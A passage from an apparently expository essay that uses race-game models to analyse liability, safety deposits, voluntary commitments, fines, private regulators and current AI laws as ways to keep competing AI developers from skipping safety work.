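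Firms can also insure themselves against liability. If the insurer can observe how careful a developer is, it can charge a careless one more, which gives the developer a reason to take care, as the threat of a lawsuit would. If the insurer cannot observe this, it will usually offer only partial cover, and the developer will take less care than it should. Without accident statistics for new AI systems, insurers would find it hard to set the right premium.

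By these criteria, Shavell finds it broadly sensible that societies leave most ordinary accidents to liability and regulate major hazards to health and the environment. AI can pose both kinds of risk. Liability suits an AI product if its victims can be identified and its maker can pay for their losses, but it is a poor substitute for regulation if the system could do vast or untraceable harm.

### What full compensation leaves out

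In Shavell's basic model, a firm that pays for all the harm it does takes the right amount of care. In a short race, such a firm would still take too little care, because it also gains by taking the prize from its rival, and compensating victims does not remove that gain. The size of this shortfall comes from an extension of Han and colleagues' race model, which does not itself include liability.

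Suppose that a disaster costs an unsafe firm everything it has gained, and that the firm must also pay L times that amount in damages. In the units used earlier, it then earns 2s(1 − (1 + L)p_r) against a safe rival and half as much against an unsafe one. Competition favours safe development if

**p_r > (1 − 1/(3s))/(1 + L)**.

Under full compensation, L equals the external harm ratio, h. When s is 1.5, the selection threshold is then 0.78/(1 + h) and the collective threshold is 0.33/(1 + h). Compensation lowers the selection threshold, but it is still 2.33 times the collective one. The two are equal only when 1 + L = 2.33(1 + h).

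| External harm ratio (h) | Collective threshold | Selection threshold, no liability | Selection threshold, full compensation | Damages that close the gap, as a multiple of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 2.5 |

For example, when h is 3 and the probability of a setback is 0.15, a firm in a safe industry earns 50 per round, counting only the prize. If it alone cuts corners, it earns 60 after allowing for full compensation. If its rival also cuts corners, each earns 30. The firms therefore still face a prisoner's dilemma even when victims are fully compensated.

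The extra damages needed to end it account for the prize the rival loses, for which the rival ordinarily cannot sue. They also depend on the speed advantage of unsafe development and the number of firms. With two firms, the factor of 2.33 falls to 1.67 if unsafe development is twice as fast as safe development and rises to 7.7 if it is only 1.1 times as fast. With five firms and the original speed advantage of 1.5, the factor is 2.8. A court would need to know all this to set the right amount. If it set damages too high, competition would favour safe development even where society gains from taking the risk.

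In a long race, liability that fully compensates outsiders can make the selection threshold equal the collective threshold. Without detection, the collective threshold is 0.5/(1 + h), where h is the harm to outsiders. If conditionally safe firms bear their own risk and pay their own damages when they copy an unsafe rival, the selection threshold is 0.5/(1 + L), where L is the liability, so the two are equal when L equals h. Each firm already takes account of its effect on the other because it expects the other to copy it, so liability only has to make it account for the harm to outsiders.

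Limited assets and unlikely lawsuits reduce L in both kinds of race. Suppose h is 9, but the firm's assets outside the race are worth only twice what it stands to gain, and victims have an even chance of suing successfully. The firm then expects to pay as much as it stands to gain, so L is 1. In a short race, competition favours safety only if the probability of a setback is above 0.39, although safety would benefit society at any probability above 0.03.

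### Damages for a catastrophe that did not happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to deal with harms too large for any firm to pay for. He argues for strict liability, compulsory insurance and a new use of punitive damages. When an AI system causes an accident that its developer can pay for, the court would add punitive damages for the much greater catastrophe that the same conduct had risked.

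Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 million from the accident and $100 million from the catastrophe. Nobody can collect $1 trillion from the developer, but a court could add $10 billion to the damages for the smaller accident. A 1% chance of paying that $10 billion adds $100 million to the developer's expected costs, so the developer would face the full expected cost of both harms before any catastrophe happened.

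This works only if smaller accidents tend to come before large ones and have the same causes. If a system behaved well until it was capable of enormous damage, there would be no smaller accident to bring to court. The court must also estimate the probability of something that has not happened, and if it overestimates, developers will be too cautious. A smaller developer might not be able to pay $10 billion either, which is the problem the proposal was meant to solve.

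In a short race, a developer might also win the prize years before a court reaches a verdict. The threat of liability would still deter a developer that expected the court to follow this approach, but not one that doubted the court would or expected to be too powerful for the verdict to matter. The proposal is most convincing for large companies whose systems fail often enough, and mildly enough, for courts to learn from the failures.

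### Money posted before deployment

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the paper that describes the "suicide region", has a different solution, which is to take the money in advance. In its model, by David Tan, two competitors decide when to deploy an AI system worth V. Deployment costs I. With probability π, the system is aligned. Otherwise, it causes a disaster that costs each competitor D. If the first to deploy takes the whole market, the expected payoffs are

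**Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I**

**Follower: −(1 − π)D**

A competitor faces the same expected loss from disaster whether it leads or follows, so that loss doesn't affect its choice. Each prefers to lead whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is.

Suppose I is 10, D is 100 and π is 0.8. The competitors will deploy once the system is worth 12.5. The leader, counting its own share of the disaster, expects to lose by deploying a system worth less than 37.5. For the two together, deployment is worthwhile only if the system is worth more than 62.5.

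If only the leader must pay K when its system is misaligned, the liability doesn't cancel out, and the leader's expected cost rises by (1 − π)K. The value at which it deploys reaches the social level when K is 2D, or 200 in this example. A liability of 100 still helps, but it raises that value only to 37.5.

Nobody would be left to collect damages after an existential disaster, so the paper proposes that developers post money before deployment, through catastrophe bonds or with an independent custodian. A developer would forfeit the money by deploying a system without independent safety certification, even if the system caused no harm.

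The figure of 2D does not fit that arrangement, because its formula assumes that the leader pays only if the system is misaligned. If the leader loses its deposit on any uncertified deployment, the deposit needs to be only 2(1 − π)D. That is 40 in the example, and it would be 2 if the chance of misalignment were 1%, while 2D would still be 200. Shavell similarly observes that a charge based on expected harm, unlike liability for actual harm, doesn't require a firm to have assets as large as the harm.

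If a misaligned system would destroy its developer, the developer has little reason to care about also losing its deposit. The deposit therefore deters the developer only if the developer would lose it even when the uncertified system works.

The paper concedes that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, and it considers the mechanism most effective against severe but survivable disasters. It argues that the deposit would also make existential disasters less likely, since both kinds come from misalignment. That depends on whether certification can detect the relevant faults. A developer might also be willing to forfeit the deposit for decisive power over its rivals.

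Even if it works, the deposit is hardly an alternative to explicit regulation, because a public authority still has to decide which systems need a certificate, who may issue one and what the tests must show. In effect, the authority bans uncertified deployment and uses the deposit to enforce the ban. Liability paid after harm can leave safety decisions to the developer, but it fails in the cases the deposit is meant to cover.

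The paper's other remedy is to guarantee the follower part of the market. In the example, a 40% share would delay deployment until the system was worth 62.5, because the follower would still earn something. Developers could in principle agree on such a share by themselves, if each could rely on the other to pay.

### Binding promises between developers

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds enforceable promises to the short race. Before a race begins, each developer decides whether to commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. A developer that refuses may cut corners without penalty, but one that agrees and then cuts corners faces a sanction.

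Developers in the model follow one of five strategies. Two types openly refuse to make an agreement, and one of them is unsafe while the other is safe anyway. A third type agrees and then cuts corners. The last two types keep their promises when their rival has also committed, but are unsafe if there is no agreement. One of these punishes cheats at its own expense, while the other leaves the punishing to others.

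The benefit is clearest from comparing a developer that commits and punishes with one that honestly refuses. Their payoffs from the prize, in units of B/2W and leaving out any cost of making the commitment, are as follows.

| A developer's conduct | Rival commits | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Commits and punishes | 1 | s(1 − p_r) |
| Refuses and is unsafe | s(1 − p_r) | s(1 − p_r) |

In the original game, a safe developer earned nothing from the prize when it met an unsafe one. Here, it learns of the refusal before the race and doesn't hold back, so it cannot fall behind. Committing does better on average against an even mix if

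1 + s(1 − p_r) > 2s(1 − p_r), or **p_r > 1 − 1/s**.

If nobody cheats, developers commit exactly when the setback probability is above the collective threshold, where an all-safe industry is better for them, so the dilemma zone vanishes. Han and colleagues' simulations are consistent with this. Developers that refuse to commit and take risks dominate when the setback probability is low, while those that commit and punish take over in the lower part of the dilemma zone. Safe development also prevails at higher probabilities.

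The result depends on the penalty for a breach, which in the model is a loss of speed for the cheat. In one set of simulations, a sanction reduces a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a safe developer. If punishing the cheat reduces the other developer's speed by 0.3, that developer still finishes first. If it reduces the punisher's speed by 1, the punisher stops entirely and the cheat wins, but only after about 198 rounds, so the prize is worth about 50 per round to the cheat instead of 150. Han and colleagues report that some cheats survive when punishing slows the punisher this much.

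Developers are also tempted to leave punishment to others. As long as nobody cheats, a developer that would never punish earns as much as one that would, so such developers can become common without anyone noticing. Cheats can then exploit them. At a setback probability of 0.5, a cheat earns 75 per round from the prize against one of them, instead of the 50 it would earn by keeping its word. An outside institution that punishes breaches removes this problem, and Han and colleagues find that it works much as peer punishment does. A milder institutional sanction, which only slows the cheat to the speed of a safe developer, has less effect in the dilemma zone.

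Han and colleagues' main argument for voluntary commitments is that punishing all unsafe development does harm in the innovation zone, as a safety mandate does. With voluntary commitments, developers in that zone decline to commit and keep their higher earnings. The institution doesn't need to know whether the risk is high or low, because it punishes only broken promises.

A developer that underestimates the risk can still prevent an agreement. If it wrongly puts the setback probability below the collective threshold, it refuses to agree, and under the model's rules its more cautious rival then becomes unsafe too.

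### What a real promise would need

In this model, only the decision to commit is voluntary, and somebody must then detect any breach and penalize the developer. Han and colleagues suggest enforcing commitments through legal contracts and damage to a developer's public reputation. A contract can impose a large penalty. Reputation works only if customers or partners care about the breach and learn of it in time, and losing customers hardly matters in a short race.

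If a company promises on its own to be safe whatever its rivals do, it plays the always safe strategy and loses the prize to any unsafe rival. If it promises to be safe only as long as its rivals are, it comes closer to the successful strategy in the model. But it then has to know what they are doing, and it may be tempted to suspect them of being unsafe when that is convenient.

An agreement can survive a right to withdraw if a developer must announce its withdrawal before it cuts corners. At a setback probability of 0.5, a developer that cheats secretly earns 75 per round from the prize. If it withdraws openly and its rival follows immediately, each earns 37.5, less than the 50 each earned under the agreement. But the notice must come early enough, because a rival that responds even one round late loses a short race.

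*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, argues that developers are more likely to cooperate if they trust others to do so and would benefit greatly from mutual cooperation. They are also more likely to cooperate if they would lose little when others fail to reciprocate, would gain little by exploiting others' cooperation, and expect a bad outcome if nobody cooperates.

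Every element of an enforceable commitment except trust corresponds to a payoff in the race. Making the promise conditional raises what a careful developer earns when its rival refuses to cooperate, from nothing to s(1 − p_r). The sanction reduces what a developer can earn by cheating, which would otherwise be 2s(1 − p_r). Neither changes what developers earn when all are safe or all are unsafe, so the commitment cannot help where developers prefer that everyone take the risk.

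Trust is harder to establish, and a developer's confidence in its own safety work can weaken it. In Tan's model, a developer has an extra reason to deploy first if it thinks a rival's system is more likely to be misaligned than its own. If the developer in the earlier example puts the chance that its own system is aligned at 0.8 and the rival's at 0.75, it will deploy when the system is worth 6.25 instead of 12.5, because it expects to prevent a riskier launch by the rival. If both developers think this way, each can believe that breaking an agreement would make the world safer.

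### Liability and commitments together

Developers voluntarily commit to safety only when they earn more by all being safe. In a short race, this requires a setback probability, p_r, above 0.33, however much harm a disaster would do to people outside the race. Liability lowers this threshold. If an unsafe developer must pay L times its stake, developers that can make enforceable promises will commit when p_r is above (1 − 1/s)/(1 + L). With full compensation, L equals h, and developers commit at the same threshold at which safe development becomes better for society.

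The table shows the setback probability above which each arrangement produces safe development when s is 1.5. It assumes that developers can pay, victims always sue and nobody can profit from cheating.

| External harm ratio (h) | Best for society | Full liability alone | Commitments alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
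| 9 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

Voluntary commitments work better than liability when most of the harm falls on the developers, but liability works better once h exceeds about 1.33. In the model, the two together could replace a safety mandate, without the enlarged damages that liability alone would require, if courts can make developers pay for the harm they do to outsiders and contracts can make them keep their promises to each other. This combination extends two separate models and has not been tested empirically.

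Both conditions are least likely to hold where the possible harm is greatest. A developer cannot pay for a catastrophe, so L falls far below h. If h is 99 but the developer can pay only four times its stake, the two remedies together produce safe development only when the probability of a setback is above 0.07, while society would benefit from it whenever that probability is above 0.003. Between those two probabilities, a regulator could require safe development directly, since such a requirement doesn't depend on the developer's assets.

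Voluntary commitments are also harder to obtain when there are more developers. Han and colleagues analyse agreements between two developers and leave larger groups to future work. If an agreement among five takes effect only when all of them join, and each independently has a 90% chance of joining, it has a 59% chance of taking effect. If four went ahead without the fifth, they would lose a winner-takes-all race to it. A public authority could instead bind only the developer that refuses. The others could then keep their agreement, and the authority would not have to write a detailed rule for the whole industry.

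## Regulating without knowing the risk or the length of the race

To regulate only in the dilemma zone, a regulator must be able to tell where that zone is. Its boundaries depend on the speed advantage and the length of the race, and whether a race falls inside them depends on the setback probability. Regulators cannot observe any of these directly, and developers may not know how dangerous a system is before they finish it. Regulators will therefore sometimes impose a harmful rule and sometimes fail to impose a helpful one. To choose sensibly, they need to know how much harm each mistake does.

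### Too early to know, too late to act

David Collingridge described this difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

If a government requires testing of driving software before anyone sells it, firms only have to change their plans, but there are no accident figures to justify the rule. Ten years later there are figures, but by then there are also millions of cars on the road and an industry built around them. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, expect the same problem with AI. They think governments will probably learn little about new capabilities until the technology is entrenched, when it will be very hard to influence who controls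 the market. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, discuss the related "pacing problem", that technology often moves faster than the law. They argue that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should want governments to make radical efforts to keep their options open.

The dilemma is worse in a short race, which may end before anyone has seen enough accidents to estimate the risk. In a long race, a regulator has time to notice a mistake and correct it.

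The precautionary principle is one response to this uncertainty. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible environmental damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A stronger version requires developers to prove that a technology is safe before they proceed. The opposite policy is to regulate only after someone has proved harm.

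### The price of each mistake

The race model can put a price on both policies. Take a short race with a speed advantage of 1.5, and let 1 stand for what each team earns per round when all are safe. If all are unsafe, each earns 1.5(1 − p_r). As long as competition would otherwise make the industry unsafe, a safety mandate changes welfare by

**1 − 1.5(1 − p_r) = 1.5p_r − 0.5.**

At a setback probability of 0.6, the mandate gains 0.4. At 0.1, it loses 0.35.

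If a regulator thinks these two probabilities are equally likely, the mandate has an average benefit of 0.025, so it is barely worth having. The regulator needs only the average probability, 0.35, to work this out, because each extra point of risk adds the same amount to the mandate's benefit. The mandate is worthwhile if the average is above 0.33. If a disaster also harms outsiders as much as it harms the developer, the cut-off halves to 0.17.

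The regulator in this example would do far better if it knew the true risk. It would impose the mandate only when the probability was 0.6, and the average gain would be 0.2 instead of 0.025. The difference of 0.175 per round is more than a sixth of what a safe team earns, and it is the most that society should give up to learn the risk.

Using the average risk can go wrong when developers know more than the regulator. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 70% chance that the setback probability is 0.1 and a 30% chance that it is 0.95. A mandate would then lose about 0.25 on average, even though the average setback probability, 0.355, seems to justify one. At 0.1 the mandate loses 0.35, and at 0.95 it gains nothing because competition would already have made the industry safe. This problem disappears if developers know as little as the regulator, because a setback probability of 0.95 doesn't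 make them careful until they discover it.

The average can also mislead when both the speed advantage and the risk are uncertain. Suppose s is either 1.2 or 1.8 and the setback probability is either 0.1 or 0.5, with each value equally likely. If the two are unrelated, an unsafe industry earns 1.05 on average, slightly more than a safe one. If the faster method is always the riskier one, it earns only 0.99. Bova and colleagues find that a belief that speed and risk go together makes the dilemma zone more likely. They add that some researchers dispute this belief, since safety work may be better targeted when the capabilities are closer.

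A regulator who has no idea of the probabilities might instead try to limit the worst mistake. A mandate does the most harm when unsafe development carries no risk, and the loss is then s − 1, or 0.5 in this example. Doing nothing does the most harm just below the selection threshold, where the loss is two thirds whatever the speed advantage. The strong precautionary principle therefore has the smaller worst-case loss if unsafe development is less than 1.67 times as fast as safe development. If it is three times as fast, the loss from a mistaken mandate could reach 2 per round.

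Harm to outsiders can easily reverse this comparison. Bova and colleagues illustrate the case of large language models with a setback probability of around 50% and a speed advantage of around 4. Counting only developers, an unsafe industry earns 2 per team, and a mandate would halve that. But if outsiders lose as much as developers do in a disaster, the same estimates give the unsafe industry a net value of zero, and a mandate would add 1 per team.

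### When a decision can wait

These calculations assume that a regulator decides only once. If the regulator can learn, and some mistakes are permanent, a policy that looks worse today can be the better choice.

Suppose that unsafe development is equally likely to be harmless or to have a setback probability of 0.6. The average probability is 0.3, which is below the cut-off, so a regulator who decides only once would permit it. Over ten periods, an unsafe industry earns an average of 10.5 per team and a safe one earns 10. Now suppose that everyone learns the true risk after the first period, and that an industry that has become unsafe cannot switch back to safe development. Mandating safety for the first period, then choosing whichever policy is better given the true risk, earns an average of 12.25 per team. The mandate gives up 0.05 in the first period, but it allows the industry to stay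 safe for the other nine if the risk turns out to be high.

If the industry could go back, permitting unsafe development first would yield 12.3, slightly more than the temporary mandate. The argument for waiting therefore holds only if the regulator learns in the meantime and the industry cannot go back. It fails if the only way to learn is to try the technology, because the regulator would then know no more after the mandate than before it.

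*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) develops the argument for waiting in a model of a whole economy. Every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may have harmful uses that will one day cause a disaster. If a disaster comes, each sector already using the new technology has some chance of being unable to switch back.

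Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one will ever happen. In their numerical example, that probability starts at 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to abandon it, and the damage in each would be one to five times the sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year, and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%. The table shows the best share of sectors to be using the new technology, calculated from their formula.

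| Years without a disaster | Probability that one will happen | Best adoption, 2.6% growth | Best adoption, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption should be slow at first and then accelerate. Surprisingly, after the first couple of decades, society should adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly than a slower-growing one. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons. The damage from misuse grows with the technology's power, so faster growth also increases the danger faster. And when growth is high, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small share of their total value.

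In the race model, a larger speed advantage has the opposite effect, because it raises the collective threshold and so favours risk-taking. The results differ because a setback in the race destroys only what the developer has gained, however fast it was going. A disaster in the economic model can leave society worse off than if it had kept the old technology, by an amount that grows every year. If the damage in a sector would be smaller than its output, faster growth favours faster adoption in the economic model too.

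The example's result depends on inputs that Acemoglu and Lensman stress are very uncertain. They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether many sectors use the technology or none do. If society learns mainly by using the technology, or can prevent misuse without giving it up, the best pace of adoption may be faster.

In the model in Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), one firm decides how far to scale up a technology that it cannot later scale down. The firm learns both by scaling up and by waiting. It may know more than the regulator, and it cares less about the harms or more about the gains than society does.

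They find that the best policy against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator caps how far the firm may scale up, revising the cap as evidence arrives. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself. The firm may go more slowly, and the regulator benefits if it does, since a firm that wants the technology more than society does would slow down only because waiting might reveal a danger. They also find that, of the policies that do best against the worst case, this is the only one a regulator would never want to abandon halfway, which matters if firms expect political promises to weaken.

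The model has only one firm, which can hold back without losing a prize to a rival. In a short race, a firm that privately learned of a danger might still go up to the cap because its competitors would. The cap would still restrain every firm, but the regulator could no longer count on firms to slow down when they know of a danger that it doesn't.

Small trials are another way to learn by doing. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) propose that a regulator first decide whether to release a system immediately or test it in a sandbox, where exposure is limited. After a test, the regulator would use the results to decide whether to release the system to the public or withdraw it. In the ten-period example, if people learn only by trying the technology and the regulator lets a tenth of the industry try it first, the average is about 12.1 per team. That is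 almost as much as if everyone could learn without any risk.

However, the trial teams must race only against one another. If they competed with firms still under the mandate, they would win the whole prize, and the race would be decided before regulators could use the trial's results.

### Fines and rewards in the wrong zone

A safety mandate forbids unsafe development whether the risk is high or low. Fines and rewards change the payoff from unsafe development, so developers can still choose it when the risk is low enough. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* compares the two in the short race. A safe team can either punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down or reward a safe rival by speeding it up. Either action also slows the team that takes it.

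Punishment works even when it slows the punishing team as much as the team it punishes. In a race of 100 rounds with s at 1.5, a sanction that slows both teams by 0.75 lowers the setback probability above which competition favours the punishing team from 0.78 to 0.67. If the sanction slows both by 1.5 or more, neither can finish, and the threshold falls to 0.33. An unsafe team then gains nothing from racing a punisher, so competition favours safety throughout the dilemma zone, though nobody wins some of the races.

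A powerful sanction that barely slows the team imposing it deters unsafe development even when the risk is low. If the sanction cuts an unsafe team's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and slows the punisher by only 0.1, the punisher wins the prize, so competition favours punishing even when unsafe development is harmless. At a setback probability of 0.1, each team earns 1 instead of the 1.35 it could have earned, the same loss that a misplaced mandate causes.

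Han and colleagues find that rewards avoid this problem. Teams that always act safely but give no rewards still receive them, so they outperform and gradually replace the teams that give them. When the risk is low, unsafe teams then replace the always safe ones, and the industry returns to the conduct that suits a low risk. In the dilemma zone, rewards usually work less well than punishment. They work better only if they slow the giver considerably but speed up the rival a great deal, as when a team gives up 1.5 of its own speed to add 3 to its rival's.

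Han and colleagues therefore conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows the risk. When a high risk is clear early on, as with new aircraft or medical products, they recommend strong sanctions.

That advice may not carry over to governments, because their results concern teams that reward and punish one another. Government subsidies don't disappear when other firms take advantage of them. In an extension of the race model, a government fine and a government reward of the same size influence competition in exactly the same way. Suppose an unsafe team pays a fine of 1 per round, which is what a safe team earns. Against an even mix of rivals, safety wins if

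1 > 3s(1 − p_r) − 2, or **p_r > 1 − 1/s**.

This is the collective threshold at any speed advantage. Paying every safe team 1 per round has the same effect. The table shows how each policy changes welfare when s is 1.5, and how much public money it raises or spends per team.

| Policy | p_r = 0.1 | p_r = 0.6 | p_r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety mandate | −0.35 | +0.40 | 0 |
| Fine for unsafe development | 0, raises 1 | +0.40 | 0 |
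| Payment for safe development | 0 | +0.40, spends 1 | 0, spends 1 |

The regulator doesn't need to know the setback probability to set this fine. Unsafe teams pay it and continue developing unsafely when the risk is low, and they switch to safe development when the risk is high. The payment has the same effect, but it also subsidises teams in the compliance zone that would have been safe anyway.

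But the fine depends on developers knowing the risk, the regulator catching every unsafe team, and disasters hurting nobody else. It also has to be very large. With a prize of 10,000, a team that is unsafe throughout the race would pay about 3,333, a third of the prize. If the regulator overestimates the prize and sets the fine at 1.5 instead of 1, competition favours safety at any setback probability above 0.11, which does much of the same harm as a misplaced mandate.

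The race model leaves out another advantage of fines. According to *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, audits and fines raise safety investment without extra public funds, although they reduce the profits from adopting AI and so might slow its spread.

Acemoglu and Lensman consider a tax on using the new technology before any disaster occurs. The tax equals the expected harm that the firm would not bear itself, so the regulator has to lower it as the danger falls. If private damage is the square root of social damage and growth is 2.6%, the tax on the sector with the greatest potential harm in their example starts at 99% of the sector's output and falls to 16% after 40 years without a disaster.

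A single tax rate for every sector can fail because it cannot change which sectors adopt first. The firms with the least to lose from a disaster will always adopt first, even if they could do the most damage. For instance, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a regulator can always improve on doing nothing by barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and leaving the others unrestricted, though it needs some idea of which sectors are most dangerous.

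Guerreiro and colleagues are more doubtful about taxes on AI. Developers disagree about the risks, and a regulator cannot see what each of them believes. A tax that is right for a well-informed developer will not stop one that wrongly thinks its system is safe. This is one reason Guerreiro and colleagues prefer testing before release.

### Paying the inspectors

Enforcing a fine or a mandate requires someone to check whether developers have done the safety work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that developers' own checks are not enough, because developers cannot foresee every risk their systems create outside the company and have a commercial interest in concluding that a system is ready. Independent auditors can help with both problems, but they have their own interests too.

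Bova and colleagues study these interests in a regulatory market, which Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019. The government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, and every AI company must hire one. Private regulators can be thorough or cursory, and being thorough is expensive. In the model, a thorough regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and a cursory one never does. Companies can see which kind they have before they decide how safe to be.

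The government can pay regulators in two ways. Under a bounty, it pays a regulator only for catching an unsafe company. Under what Bova and colleagues call vigilant incentives, it pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that let an unsafe company through. The table shows a regulator's profit if the payment is 1.2 and thoroughness costs 1, as in their main example.

| How companies behave | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, cursory | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, cursory |
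|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails completely because a thorough regulator makes companies behave safely, which leaves it nobody to catch and no income. It stops investing, and companies go back to skipping safety work. New risks could then go largely unnoticed, which Bova and colleagues compare to credit rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2007–08. Vigilant incentives reward the regulator for deterrence, so being thorough is profitable when companies respond to it. But if companies become safe out of habit, a cursory regulator earns six times as much as a thorough one, and regulation becomes less thorough until unsafe conduct returns.

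Bova and colleagues also compare this market with a government inspectorate that is always thorough and just as good at catching unsafe companies. The inspectorate eliminates unsafe conduct throughout the dilemma zone, while the market leaves some unsafe companies there. In the innovation zone, however, society would prefer companies to take risks, and the inspectorate still punishes them for it. The market mostly doesn't, because private regulators there cannot deter unsafe conduct and lose their payment when they miss it, so they stop being thorough.

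The market does less harm here because its inspectors stop working, which is a strange advantage. This advantage also matters much less if a disaster would hurt the public. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that once external harm is large enough, over-regulation is no longer a major concern, and the government can afford more generous payments and better detection.

To take the payment back, the government must also be able to discover later that a regulator missed something, so private regulators cannot fully replace public expertise. Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more for regulators that they think will judge them favourably. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), a related model that adds the users of AI systems as players, also finds that regulators' incentives are important.

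### What current laws look at

In The Conversation, Han and colleagues advise regulators to establish how long different AI races are likely to last and to apply different rules accordingly, because one rule for all races will lead to some outcomes that are far from ideal. *To Regulate or Not* makes this sound manageable, since it says a regulator needs to know only whether the breakthrough can come early or late, not exactly when.

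The main laws on advanced AI use other criteria. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, protect it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26 operations. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

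None of these laws measures the setback probability, the speed advantage or the length of the race. Their criteria correspond only loosely to quantities in the model.

| Criterion | Closest quantity in the model | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Harm a disaster could do to outsiders | Dangerous models that need little computing power |
| Annual revenue | Interim benefit and ability to pay | Firms that have staked everything on the prize |
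| Intended use | Harm a disaster could do to outsiders | Pressure to finish first |

The last row refers to another part of the EU's law. Acemoglu and Lensman note that the original proposal set stricter rules for "high risk" uses such as running critical infrastructure. They think their results support this approach, provided governments update the rules as they learn more.

Revenue is the criterion that fits the model least well. A company with large sales has a high interim benefit, which makes a race longer in the model's sense and weakens the company's temptation to skip safety work. A company with no products and a large computing budget is closer to the pure short-race case, yet it faces lighter duties under SB 53. The revenue limit makes more sense as a way to spare small firms costs they can hardly afford.

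A criterion based on race length would be very hard to apply. The regulator would need to know how much a company expects to earn from a breakthrough, how soon, and how this compares with its current sales. It would have to rely on the company's own forecasts, and if long races had lighter rules, the company would have an incentive to understate the earnings and exaggerate the wait. Computing power is far easier to check, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins.

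The regulator may also lose little by ignoring race length. At a setback probability of 0.4, Han and colleagues' advice reverses between short and long races. In the short race from the earlier tables, a mandate gains each team 4.8 per round, or 480 in 100 rounds. In the long race, conditionally safe teams would be careful anyway, so the same mandate changes almost nothing. The regulator only misses the chance to encourage risk-taking, which would have gained each team 0.2 per round, or 20 in 100 rounds. It would also have many thousands of rounds left to change course.

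This comparison uses a prize of 10,000 in both races. In a long race, a mandate does harm if the setback probability is below 0.25, and each team could lose up to 1 per round. But a regulator who is unsure about the length could lose more by treating a short race as a long one than by making the opposite mistake. If a disaster would harm outsiders more than the developer, the advice for long races no longer reverses.

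The best argument for simple criteria is that they can apply to rules that do little damage when misplaced. SB 53 requires developers to disclose how they manage risk, report critical safety incidents and keep to their own published plans, without telling them which tests to run. In the innovation zone, these requirements add some paperwork and perhaps a short delay, whereas a full safety mandate would cost the industry up to a third of its earnings. The reports can also provide evidence about the setback probability, which no regulator currently has.

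But disclosure will not stop a short race. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer subject to its heaviest duties. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the model, the fine that makes developers choose correctly is about a third of the prize. If a developer expects a breakthrough to be worth many times its current sales, even the European fine is far too small to change its decision.

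Both laws allow for revision. The European Commission can change the computing threshold or apply the rules to a model below it, and developers can argue that a model above it is not dangerous. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year. These provisions are closer to an adaptive speed limit than a fixed rule would be, but a yearly review helps only if the race lasts long enough for the next review to affect it.

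## How people, language models and AI companies behave in such races

In the race model, developers do safety work unless skipping it benefits them more. Fernández Domingos and Han used a game to test whether people behave this way, and a second group of researchers had language models, the systems behind chatbots, play the same game. Neither experiment can show how AI companies behave, but the companies' conduct in 2026 gives some evidence.

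### People in a two-company race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each participant ran one of two competing companies and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. The payoffs per round were those of the basic model. Safe development moved a company forward by one step and unsafe development by one and a half. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, worth £2.

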